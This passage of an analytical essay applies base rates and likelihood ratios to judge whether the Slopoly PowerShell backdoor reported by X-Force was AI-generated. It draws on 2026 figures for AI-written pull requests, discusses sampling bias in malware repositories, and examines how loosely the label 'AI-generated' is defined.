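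Multiplying ratios in this way is correct only if the features are independent within each group, so that a human programmer who writes thorough comments is no more likely than any other to choose accurate names. In the example, 10% of human-written backdoors have all four features because the same tidy programmers produce all four. If the features were independent and each appeared in 10% of human-written backdoors, only one in 10,000 would have all four. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore expect none of the 700 human-written backdoors to have all four, when 70 do.

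Real features don't overlap this completely, so the second, third and fourth should add some evidence. Their combined ratio is probably higher than the ratio for any one feature, but far below the product of all four. The same caution applies to the false label. Its ratio of 3 compares tidy AI-written scripts with tidy human-written ones, and a ratio measured across all scripts might be different.

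### What the base rate might have been

Nobody appears to have measured what share of new malware is written by AI. The closest substitutes are figures for ordinary software. Most of these concern pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer or an AI agent submits to a project.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI use in pull requests to about 1,000 projects. AI World (2026) counted pull requests that named an AI agent as co-author, across a million repositories of critical open-source software. GitHub counted pull requests first drafted by an agent, as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). *Agentic Much* (2026) estimated how many of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents.

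| Period in 2026 | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Pull requests with traces of AI use | 10.3% | *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* |
| February | Projects that had adopted coding agents | 22–29% | *Agentic Much* |
| March | Pull requests begun by an agent | 17% | EconoTimes |
| April–June | Pull requests with traces of AI use | 16.8% | *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* |
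| May | Pull requests with an agent as co-author | 10% | AI World |
| September | Pull requests begun by an agent | Over 40% | EconoTimes |

X-Force found Slopoly in early 2026, so the September figure is too late to use as its base rate. With the illustrative ratios of 4 and 3, a base rate of 17% gives a final probability of 71%, while 40% gives 89%. The same script would therefore be noticeably more likely to be AI-generated if it came from September rather than March.

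Counts that rely on traces also miss a lot of AI-written code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several methods to find 850,157 commits (saved changes to a project) made with the coding tool Claude Code. Searching only for the tool's own account would have found 3.3% of them. Other tools change code under the programmer's name and leave almost no trace in the commits.

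*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues that AI generated 29–30% of the Python functions from US contributors to GitHub at the end of 2024. That is higher than several of the later counts above. Functions and pull requests are different units, but unlabelled AI code may explain part of the gap.

Some of the figures could also be too high for this purpose. A pull request with traces of AI use may still be mostly a person's work, and a project can adopt an agent without using it for much. Agents can submit many small changes in a day, so their share of pull requests can be higher than their share of programs.

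Malware writers may use AI to write code more or less often than other programmers do. They often need short, disposable scripts, which models write well, and no employer stops them from running code that nobody has reviewed. But they can also reuse older malware or public hacking tools, and some may avoid commercial chatbots because the provider could keep a record. Hive0163 had its own developers and an existing PowerShell backdoor.

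For a script from early 2026, 10% and 30% are therefore both reasonable starting points. A base rate of 60% would probably mean that criminals were well ahead of most open-source programmers in their use of AI. This is possible for simple scripts, but nobody has shown it. Check Point advises assuming AI involvement by default but gives no figure.

### Why malware repositories are a poor sample

Counting the AI-written files in a large sample from a repository such as VirusTotal would not reliably measure the base rate, because the files people choose to upload are not a representative sample of what attackers use. Researchers upload their own experiments and altered copies of real malware, as X-Force did with its redacted version of Slopoly. A script that an attacker used once and deleted may never reach a repository.

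Counting files also gives too much weight to malware that exists in many versions. If a builder produced 500 slightly different copies of a human-written backdoor, they would outnumber a single AI-written script by 500 to one, even though the backdoor and the script were each written only once.

A more basic problem is that someone has to decide which files are AI-written before calculating a base rate. If analysts identify them by their extensive comments, the base rate already reflects that evidence. Starting from that rate and then multiplying by a ratio for Slopoly's comments would count the evidence twice. A base rate drawn from Arctic Wolf's 22,331 matches would have this problem.

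A better sample would include every new PowerShell backdoor that investigators recovered from victims over a few months, with each program counted once. The investigators would also need to establish who or what wrote each one without relying on style. Development records could show this, but they are so rare that the study may not be feasible.

### What "AI-generated" leaves open

Companies count different things when they report how much of their code is AI-generated. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, collects several of these claims. Google's 75% is the share of new code that is AI-generated and approved by engineers. Stripe counts pull requests that contain no human-written code, and reports more than 1,300 a week. A model's draft that an engineer had partly rewritten could not count towards Stripe's total, but might count towards Google's.

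*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that programmers often mix AI-written and human-written code and do not always mark which is which. Khosravani and Mockus had to separate commits that an agent had authored from those that only credited one.

Slopoly probably had several contributors even if a model wrote most of it. Someone would have prompted the model for the script and perhaps edited it, and someone turned it into a template for the builder. IBM's report describes the script as "likely generated by a builder" and also as developed by an LLM. Both can be true, because the builder could have filled in the settings of a script that a model had already written.

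The label would fit other possible origins less well. A person could have written the backdoor and used a chatbot only to add comments and rename the variables, which would account for much of the tidiness X-Force noticed. Or a person could have designed the messages between the client and the server and had a model write the code. "AI-generated" would then describe the text of the script but not its design.

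This distinction also affects the calculation, because the base rate and the likelihood ratios must refer to the same claim. Tidy comments are better evidence that a model worked on the script at some point than that it wrote most of it. Suppose the evidence gave an 84% probability that a model had contributed to Slopoly, and that in one in five such cases it had only tidied or extended a person's code. The probability that Slopoly was AI-generated would then be 67%.

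X-Force could have made its claim more exact by saying which part of the malware it covered and what the model had contributed. For example, it could have written that an LLM probably (55–80%) wrote most of the lines in the recovered client, apart from the settings, but that it did not know how much a person had edited those lines or who wrote the server and the builder. It could have separately stated its level of confidence and explained that the judgement relied on the style of a single script.
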